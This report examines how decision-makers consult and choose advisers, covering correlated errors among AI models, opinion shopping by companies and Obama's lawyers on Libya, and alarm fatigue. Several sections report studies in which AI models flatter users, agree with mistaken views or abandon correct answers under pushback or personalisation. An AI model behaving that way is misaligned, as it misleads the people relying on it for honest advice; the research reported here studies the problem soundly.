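Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones had mixed results. The leading models' errors correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of five small open models, so a panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the leading models alone. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. The mixed panel did slightly better than the others on a second dataset, about safe and unsafe answers, where the leading models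 were right only about 70% of the time.

None of these studies asked models to find a hidden flaw in a plan. Researchers could test this more directly by planting fatal flaws in realistic plans and counting how often all the models miss the same flaw. This would also avoid most doubts about the answer key, because the researchers would know what they had planted.

### Open-ended answers

A principal who asks what could go wrong with his plan needs different models to give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. To measure similarity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers that had similar meanings. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor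 about time, the models most often answered, by far, that time is a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that such figures exaggerate the convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that even those expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained after this comparison, since similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among pairs with different ideas. People have long compared time to a river too, and neither team has usable human data to show whether the models' answers are more alike than people's.

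In Schaeffer's own sample of 15 newer models, about 80% of the answers still used the river. The team also tried rewording the request, in one version telling the model to work out what most language models would write and then write something different. Across twelve topics, the most effective versions reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the team could classify, but they did not significantly increase the number of different ideas. Similarly, a principal who asks each model for objections that the others are unlikely to raise might hear the obvious objection less often without hearing many new ones.

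### Where common blind spots come from

Nobody has established why models from different developers err alike, but there are several plausible causes:

- Developers train on much of the same text. A mistake that is common on the web, or a fact that is missing from it, can affect every model.
- Models learn from text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the similar answers they found.
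- Developers use similar methods to make models helpful and safe, and may teach them the same habits and the same reluctance.
- Developers test their models in similar ways, so they may fix the same weaknesses and overlook the same ones.

The evidence on whether safety training makes models' errors more similar is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common method for teaching preferences, and the correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This kind of training alone probably doesn't explain the high correlations, though large developers' methods may have a different effect.

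The principal can himself cause every model to miss the same problem by describing his plan to each in the same words. If Kennedy had asked three models about the Bay of Pigs without mentioning that the exiles' bombers were obsolete, all three might have assumed that the bombers could do their job.

### Mixtures of values

The results are more encouraging for advisers with different preferences. Collina and colleagues' theorems rely on a weighted average of advisers' preferences, and they used three datasets to test how closely such an average can match a user's preferences.

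The first, ETHICS, contains descriptions of moral situations. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 of them under instructions to answer as an everyday person, and the researchers treated these ratings as the user's. The 100 advisers were the same model with reworded versions of those instructions. The second, MovieLens, contains film ratings. The average human viewer served as the user, and the 100 advisers were again variations of one prompt. For both datasets, the researchers chose the weights using some of the items and tested the mixture on the rest. With 100 advisers, the best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser on ETHICS, and 71–75% less on MovieLens. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best adviser.

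A hundred versions of one prompt are a poor substitute for independent developers, because the underlying model's biases can affect every version. Collina and colleagues got similar results when they started from six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, but these were also prompts rather than separately developed models.

OpinionQA, the third dataset, is closer to a real market. It contains answers by Americans and by nine language models to Pew Research Center survey questions. The researchers sampled 50 people for each group of questions and tried to match each person's answers with a mixture of models. The best mixture matched the answers better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match. However, the nine models came from only two developers, OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

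All three tests measure average error, whereas the theorems limit the error for every action in every state of the world. A mixture could match a person's views on most questions and still be far off on the one that matters most to her. The tests also concern values and tastes, so they don't show whether a principal's advisers share mistakes about facts.

### Merging the answers

Some products already send one question to models from several developers. *LLM Council*, a small open-source program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2025, sends the user's question to several models and has them rank each other's answers with the models' names hidden. A "chairman" model then writes the final reply. Companies can build similar systems through services such as OpenRouter, which Chen used to reach the 67 models. Some systems choose one model for each question, some take a vote, and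 some have a model combine the answers.

Chen found it hard to beat the best single model by choosing among several. On one mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%. A perfect selector, which used a correct model whenever there was one, would have scored 96.7%. Of four programs that tried to choose the right model for each question, the most successful achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another program, which used GPT-5-mini to choose, picked the same model every time.

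A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily win the vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a right answer about as often (98.7%).

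The more serious loss for a principal is the disagreement itself. If two models approve of a plan and a third thinks the bombers are too old to destroy the enemy's air force, a merged answer may give that objection half a sentence or leave it out. George listed this kind of hidden disagreement as a malfunction.

The principal would do better to read the separate answers, starting with the one that disagrees. The models share so many mistakes that approval from a second and third model adds little to approval from the first. A contradiction is more useful because at least one model must be wrong, and he has a specific point to check. But seeing every answer also lets him choose the one he likes best.

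## Evidence on principals who choose or configure their advisers

A principal who reads several separate answers can look for the mistake in his plan or for somebody who approves of it. If he wants approval, he has four ways to get past an objection without dealing with it:

1. He can keep asking until someone agrees.
2. He can replace the adviser who objects.
3. He can instruct the adviser not to object. Most of Han and Martelaro's students did this when they told their AI critic to leave some of their ideas alone.
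4. He can decide which advice goes on record or reaches other people. Officials did so when they presented the scripted victory in Millennium Challenge as support for their ideas.

Asking around and replacing advisers are both forms of adviser shopping. All four acts can defeat a well-designed debate because the principal usually sets it up. A president can dismiss George's custodian, and whoever creates a red team can pick members who already lean one way, as the organisers of Team B did.

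### Why independent advisers help an insincere principal

Suppose a plan is bad, and each honest adviser wrongly approves it 20% of the time, independently of the others. A principal who asks five of them gets at least one approval unless all five refuse, so his chance of getting one is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

A sincere principal who asks the same five advisers and follows the majority goes wrong only about 6% of the time.

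| Advisers asked | A majority approves the bad plan | At least one approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 67.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 86.6% |

Independence among advisers therefore helps the insincere principal as well as the sincere one. If the advisers always made the same mistakes, both columns would stay at 20% however many advisers the principal asked. Correlated errors make a panel of AI models less useful as a check, but they also make it harder for a principal to shop among the models for the answer he wants.

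A principal who keeps asking advisers until one approves his plan can show that approval to a board or a cabinet. Suppose honest advisers, judging independently, approve a good plan 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If the principal asked only one adviser, an approval is four times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. If he was prepared to ask up to five and show only the approval, it is about 1.5 times as likely, so the board learns very little from it. If the board knew that four advisers had refused before the fifth approved, it should become much more suspicious of the plan, because that sequence is 64 times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one.

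### Auditors and pay consultants

Investors rely on an outside auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditor and can replace it. When a company switches auditors to get a better opinion, accountants call it "opinion shopping." This is hard to detect, because a company in serious trouble may improve its chances of a good opinion by switching and still get a bad one from the new auditor.

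Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this problem by estimating what opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice, and concluded that companies did shop successfully. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then studied auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998. Companies tended to dismiss their auditor when a new one was less likely to give an unfavourable opinion. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of dismissals, though he inferred this from predicted opinions because nobody observed the managers' motives. The dismissals attributed to opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than others, presumably because managers by then had a good idea of what the auditor would write.

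Companies may also shop for audit opinions within a single firm. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) found that companies in China got better opinions by influencing the firm's decision to change the partner in charge of their audit. This was more likely to work for clients that were economically important to the firm. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found no such effect in Spain, where companies succeeded by changing audit firms. A regulator who watched only for changes of firm would therefore miss the kind of shopping found in China.

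*Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* provides similar evidence about the consultants who advised large British companies on executive pay from 2002 to 2008. Executives got bigger salary rises in years when their company switched its main consultant, and more of their pay came as bonuses and less as shares. Hiring additional consultants was not associated with bigger rises. For someone shopping for a favourable opinion, replacing an adviser may therefore be more useful than adding one. But the correlation doesn't prove that anyone was shopping, because a company that has already decided to raise pay might hire a new consultant to work out the details.

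Competition among audit firms seems to make opinion shopping easier. The Trusted Professional's *Study*, an article from New York's society of accountants, reports research that found more opinion shopping where firms competed more. The protection that competition gives in Collina and colleagues' models doesn't apply here, because a company that shops for an opinion wants a favourable one. Companies also shopped more for opinions on their internal financial controls when investors were optimistic, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*.

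### The legal opinions on Libya

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign against the Libyan government, and NATO soon took over the campaign. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end American involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress has authorised it. Congress had not done so when the 60 days ran out on 20 May.

In June, Charlie Savage of *The New York Times* reported that President Obama's lawyers had given him conflicting advice on the Libya operation (the article is available on Truthout as *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*). Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, believed that the operation amounted to hostilities and that Obama therefore had to end it or scale it back. Obama sided with other senior lawyers who disagreed,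 including Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and continued the operation.

The order of events makes this look like shopping for legal advice. According to a later account by Savage, summarised in Lawfare's *More on the Decline of OLC*, Johnson circulated a paper as the deadline approached, arguing that the United States could comply with the law by going from bombing to a supporting role. Krass basically agreed but did not circulate a memorandum, and Koh's own office put out one with a similar conclusion. Johnson's view appeared to be the consensus until Obama decided not to scale the operation back. The legal theory he adopted seems to have prevailed because it allowed what he had already decided to do.

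On the other hand, Obama did not dismiss or silence anyone. He heard officials who disagreed before deciding, which is what George wanted presidents to do. But Johnson and Krass were advising him on a limit to his own power. The Office of Legal Counsel normally settles what the law means for the whole executive branch, and *George W Obama and OLC* (2011), a post on a law professors' blog, called it unusual for a president to overrule its head. Hearing several advisers usually helps a president choose a policy, but when he asks whether he may do something, it makes it more likely that one of them will say yes.

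The office was never fully independent of the president, who appoints its head. *Libya and “Hostilities”* (2011), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*'s online forum, points out that the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman defended the office over Libya after devoting much of a book to attacking how the executive branch interprets the law. Jack Goldsmith, who drew attention to Savage's report in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011), had led the office in 2003 and 2004 and withdrawn opinions it wrote a year or two earlier to approve harsh interrogations. A president can therefore get a convenient opinion by going around the office or by putting a sympathetic lawyer in it.

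### Instructing an AI adviser

The user of an AI system can write a sentence telling it to stop objecting, whereas a president who wants Johnson to stop has to persuade or remove him. Most systems accept a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins, and many let users add custom instructions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much such instructions matter. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and tested how often it agreed with opinions a user had expressed. They also had a simulated user push back repeatedly against its answers to factual questions.

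| System prompt | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

A principal can get agreement from an AI adviser without asking for it. In a test described in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on certain disputed topics 93% of the time when the prompt set up a chat with a casual friend. It agreed 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. The model was the same throughout, so the instructions alone produced the difference.

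An organisation can also train objections out of a model by accident. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on 20 such schemes and on 20 that rewarded the opposite qualities. Models trained for the pleasant qualities agreed when they shouldn't have about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and among qualities chosen at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. A ministry that asks for a "supportive" assistant might still get one that corrects the minister less.

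### Memory and personalization

Many assistants now keep notes about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. When the description fitted the user, unwarranted agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to what the description said about the user.

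The user's manner had a larger effect than the description. Without any description, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it. The principals who most need an objection are therefore the least likely to get one, even if they change no settings.

Memory products can also lose the adviser's half of a conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view, ran them through three commercial memory products, and asked models a related question. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one that the user's mistake implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, but 41.2% of the time with only the notes extracted by a product called Mem0. On science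 questions the increase was small, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The notes often kept the user's claim and dropped the correction. With Mem0, it made hardly any difference whether the assistant had originally supported the user or argued with him, but the rate fell to about 7% when the user had admitted his mistake. This automates the choice of which advice goes on record, because the system keeps the principal's opinion but tends to lose an objection unless he accepted it. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by also storing the assistant's replies and by summarising the whole conversation.

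The previous two papers used invented users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) instead collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, and tested how models answered requests for personal advice. Memory profiles based on the conversations increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

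*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports more encouraging results from nine models. Personal details about the user made the models warmer in every setting. When a model was giving personal advice, the details also made it more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem, since it could point to a trait that might be causing the trouble. In debates, however, they made models more open to the user's position. Knowing the principal well can thus help an AI adviser to object, much as it helps a human one, if the system presents the model as an adviser and not as a companion or debate partner.

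### Do people prefer advisers who agree?

These settings matter less when people choose to be challenged, as some do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8% of the online discussions it examined were about prompts or instructions to make chatbots less sycophantic. Some users had told the chatbot to look for faulty reasoning and challenge it.

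People who would choose an adviser that challenges them may be a minority. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the version that agreed. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise reports that people trusted a validating model more and were more willing to use it again.

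Naveed and Fain's participants also preferred less resistance. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on their emails. They rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions above the one with no special instructions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer the best evidence against the worry. They gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions, asked which way each person was leaning, and let some of them talk to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic by their measure, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still moved people away from their first leanings on average, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Of 249 experts the researchers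 surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. A version told to flatter more had a weaker effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

Together, these results suggest that people dislike advisers that agree with them less than ordinary chatbots do, but don't want much more agreement either. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the current level but not to raise it. People can also accept an unwelcome conclusion if the adviser seems to share their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among three AI advisers. The most popular, chosen by 40%, argued from the person's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. This preference weakened when people considered using the advisers for new tasks.

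None of these participants had announced a policy or risked their career on one. Ratings are also weak evidence of influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI advisers to be both more trustworthy and more sycophantic than human ones, but gave the same amounts to charity whichever they had consulted.

### Changing the model or the supplier

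Owners have changed their AI systems because of the answers the systems gave. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. According to *The New York Times*, Grok cited polarisation fed by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. Companies can also make a model less agreeable, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users too much.

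Governments can change suppliers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The dispute was about permitted uses, not advice, but an official who disliked a model's advice could replace the model in the same way. A ministry could also rewrite its own assistant's instructions without anyone outside knowing, whereas Musk made his promise in public.

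### Four safeguards and what they cost

A log of every adviser the principal asked would let others give less weight to an approval he got by luck after asking several. AI systems make such a log easy to keep because the software can record each question, the instructions in force and the answer. But a log can also discourage a principal from asking a naive question or testing a half-formed idea, and he can avoid it by using a private account. Disclosure alone may not stop principals from shopping for a favourable opinion. American companies already had to report a change of auditor, and any recent disagreement with the old one, when Lennox estimated that such shopping explained 17% of auditor dismissals.

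Naming a fixed panel in advance stops the principal from adding advisers until one approves. The panel also needs a rule for interpreting its answers, because a principal who needs only one approval from a panel of three would still get it for 49% of bad plans. However, a fixed panel may know little about the question that comes up, and its members may become as predictable as Ball was to Johnson. An AI panel also changes whenever a developer updates or retires one of its models.

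Neither safeguard helps if the principal fills the panel with friendly advisers. If each of five friendly advisers approves a bad plan 60% of the time, a majority of them approves it 68% of the time, about as often as the shopper finds one approval among five honest advisers. So somebody else must appoint or configure at least some of the advisers. Companies use audit committees for this purpose. Lennox found that the committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals that looked like opinion shopping, but those dismissals had still gone ahead. In 2002, Congress made the audit committees of listed companies directly responsible for hiring auditors.

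A parliament or an inspector could write an AI adviser's standing instructions and prevent the principal from changing them. Whoever writes them gains influence over every decision and may have interests of their own. The principal may also ignore an adviser he didn't choose, or privately use a more pleasant one. Leaders who fear their own officials, such as those Jost describes, would have particular reason to refuse this arrangement.

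A duty to answer objections in writing lets principals choose their own advisers but makes it harder to ignore what those advisers say. Writing an answer takes time, which is scarce in a crisis, and a leaked answer can embarrass the government. The duty could also become a formality, since a language model can draft a polished reply to any objection in seconds. It would be more effective if the objector could say whether the reply addressed the objection. During the Libya operation, the administration gave Congress a written argument that the operation did not amount to hostilities, but Congress learned from the press that the Pentagon's lawyer and the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel had disagreed.

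### The principal's right to choose

A principal has good reasons to control his advisers. They may be wrong, biased or obstructive, and if he could never replace them, they would have some of his power without his responsibility. Voters can remove a president, for example, but not his lawyers. Obama's critics could not show that Johnson and Krass had read the law correctly, and no court settled the question. A company that replaces an overly cautious auditor with a more reasonable one has done nothing wrong. A user who tells a chatbot to stop lecturing him may be tired of irrelevant warnings.

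This is a strong argument for letting the principal overrule advice and, in most cases, choose who gives it, but a weaker one for letting him hide that he has done so. Obama could have continued the operation and told Congress that his lawyers were divided.

The timing of a change of adviser, and the reason for it, can help others judge whether a leader is looking for someone who will agree with him. A president who replaces an adviser for poor work before hearing her view of his plan is probably not doing this. If he replaces her the week after she objects, he should be able to name a fault that would have bothered him equally if she had approved. The same test works for an AI system. A minister who finds its warnings too long can ask it to shorten them without asking it to give fewer.

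## Field data on warnings that people stop heeding

A minister who asks his AI adviser for fewer warnings may want approval, but he may also be getting more warnings than he can read. Researchers have measured how doctors, nurses, computer users and programmers respond to the large numbers of automatic warnings they already get.

### Habituation and reasonable discounting

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a repeated signal. It happens largely without thought and affects responses to true warnings as well as false ones. Reasonable discounting is a judgement that a source's next warning deserves less weight because the source is usually wrong. "Alarm fatigue", the usual term in hospitals, can refer to either.

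Habituation and discounting call for different remedies. A habituated person should respond better after a rest, or when the warning looks different. A person who discounts a source should respond better only if its warnings become more accurate, or if he can tell which ones to take seriously. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician describes discounting without habituation, saying that the hospital's alerts cause no fatigue because they are so ineffective that staff don't rely on them.

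An invented example shows how quickly it becomes reasonable to discount an adviser's objections. Suppose a principal must decide on 200 plans, of which 10 are flawed. An eager AI adviser objects to 90% of the flawed plans and 60% of the sound ones, so it raises 9 correct objections and 114 mistaken ones. A selective adviser also objects to 90% of the flawed plans, but to only 10% of the sound ones. The last column of the table assumes that the principal has time to examine 30 objections properly and picks them at random if there are more.

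| Adviser | Objections | Correct objections | Flaws the principal finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager: objects to 90% of flawed plans and 60% of sound ones | 123 | 9 (7%) | about 2 |
| Selective: objects to 90% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones | 28 | 9 (32%) | 9 |
| Selective but less perceptive: objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones | 25 | 6 (24%) | 6 |

An objection from the eager adviser raises the chance that a plan is flawed only from 5% to 7%, so a principal can reasonably give it little weight. The less perceptive adviser misses four of the ten flaws but still protects him better than the eager one, because he has time to read everything it writes. The eager adviser makes about 13 false objections for every true one, while the first selective adviser makes about two. On the invented figures for Israel's devil's-advocate office, only the second record would justify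 calling up the reserves.

### Prescribing alerts

Hospital software alerts doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another that interacts with it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of how doctors respond to these alerts. The doctors overrode 46% to 96% of them, depending on the study.

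These figures do not show that doctors ignore good advice, because reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The share was at least 63% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. But all five studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the explanations for alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and roughly 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and under 1% of the drug alerts.

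The number of patients clinicians saw did not affect how often they accepted reminders. But for each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. This looks more like discounting than habituation, since a repeat seldom tells a clinician anything new. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, and 52% when they had accepted it.

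Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had been getting the vaccine elsewhere. The test could have missed habituation, because these clinicians already saw thousands of reminders a year in the same format and may have habituated to it before the new ones appeared.

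Evidence from longer periods is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large American medical centres overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

Clinicians have heeded more selective alerts more consistently. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 such alerts between 2020 and 2024, with no significant change from year to year. They accepted about 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller and 40% when the patient had one. Presumably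 they were still reading the alerts and judged that patients who had tolerated the drug before were at less risk.

### Hospital alarms

Bedside monitors produce an even larger share of useless warnings. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of care on a children's hospital ward, with 38 nurses and 100 patients. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nurses outside the room typically took about ten minutes to respond.

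Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They could still pick out the alarms that mattered most. The number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to their speed, which counts against short-term habituation. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suggested exposure over a much longer period may matter more. Nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as the others (4.4 minutes against 8.8). But experienced nurses may be better at guessing which alarms are false, and the study can't distinguish that skill from habituation.

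Newer devices have not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of sensors that patients wear on the ward, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. In some cases staff disabled the alarms.

### Repeated security warnings

Experiments on computer security provide the clearest evidence of habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while showing them 40 warnings, each four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest appeared with a new colour, symbol or animation each time.

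Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings were repeated, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It declined more slowly for the warnings that changed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, had found a sharp drop in activity after only the second showing. Discounting can hardly explain these results, because the participants only rated how severe each warning was and could not learn whether any of them was true.

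Vance and colleagues then tested whether habituation changes behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday from an online store. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos.

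| Warning design | Dangerous apps rejected at the start | Dangerous apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Varied among 16 designs | 87% | 76% |

The warnings were equally accurate in both groups, so habituation probably accounts for most of the 21-point gap at the end. The decline from 87% to 76% is harder to interpret because the apps were safe. Students who ignored a warning may have seen that nothing bad happened, which would be a good reason to discount the next one.

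### AI comments on code

Programmers already work with AI critics every day. When a developer proposes a change to a program, an AI tool can review it and comment on particular lines. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 such comments from 341 open-source projects.

| AI tool | Comments | Marked as resolved | Functional defects, as a share of resolved comments |
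|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 89% |

These rates are far higher than those for prescribing alerts, but they don't measure how many faults the comments fixed. Alenezi (2026) points out in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* that closing a discussion doesn't show that anybody repaired the code, and that a later change can bring a repaired fault back. The rates also depend on what the tools comment on. Copilot had the highest rate, but over 80% of its resolved comments concerned something other than a functional defect, such as documentation, which is often easy to fix. A principal could similarly accept most of an AI adviser's objections and reject the few that threaten his plan. Results also vary between studies. Earlier research that Cynthia and colleagues cite found that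 60–70% of comments from language models stayed unresolved.

Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions to find out why developers leave comments unresolved. In 112 of them (24%), the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way. In 67 (14%), the comment was wrong, and in 11 (2%), the developer dismissed the comment as worthless. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

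The true share of trivial comments is probably higher than 2%, because developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments and few people bother to answer a trivial one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research which found that AI reviews of AI-written code concentrate on style and cover deeper problems less.

### Remedies

The most direct way to keep people from discounting objections is to raise the threshold for making one. According to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists at one hospital overrode 93% of drug-interaction alerts before it retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterward, a small improvement. The AI facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested used this kind of threshold for its objections.

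A threshold can do harm if software sets it by learning what the user accepts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used 66,329 interactions at a technology company to predict, partly from a developer's record of accepting earlier suggestions, whether the developer would accept a piece of code before the software displayed it. Hiding suggestions that are likely to be rejected could save programmers a lot of pointless reading. But if a principal rejects every criticism of his favourite policy, a filter of this kind would learn to hide that criticism from him, much as if he had shopped for advisers who agreed with him.

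Ranking objections by severity avoids some of this danger, because the less serious ones remain available. The nurses' quick response to lethal heart rhythms suggests that people can keep heeding a severe warning among thousands of useless ones if they can recognise it. However, an AI adviser would have to judge how badly a plan might fail, rather than measure it as a monitor measures a heart rhythm. If it called too many flaws fatal, people would soon stop heeding the label.

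The top-ranked objections could also interrupt the principal. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted their work than to those that did not. Some hospital systems also use "hard stops", which prevent a doctor from continuing. A hard stop would be inappropriate for a principal because it would give the adviser a veto.

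An adviser who can raise only a fixed number of objections has to choose which ones matter most. In a randomised trial of public-health messages to clinicians, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, each additional message per week cut by 41% the odds that a recipient would remember the content. Ancker's own figures imply that an extra warning can reduce the total number people act on. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate would fall from 20% to 14%, a 30% drop, and she would accept only 0.56 per visit. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the fall, but Ancker's study compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may also have had more complicated patients.

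The best limit on the number of warnings is unclear. The paper on tobacco alerts proposes two or three per visit but does not test that limit. A limit can also exclude the objection that matters, so an adviser should list the remaining objections where the principal or his staff can consult them.

Varying the form of a warning worked well in Vance's experiment, and a language model can easily reword every objection. But rewording only counters habituation. If the eager adviser in the example varied its wording, the principal might read all 114 mistaken objections attentively, which would waste his time and give him even better reasons to distrust it.

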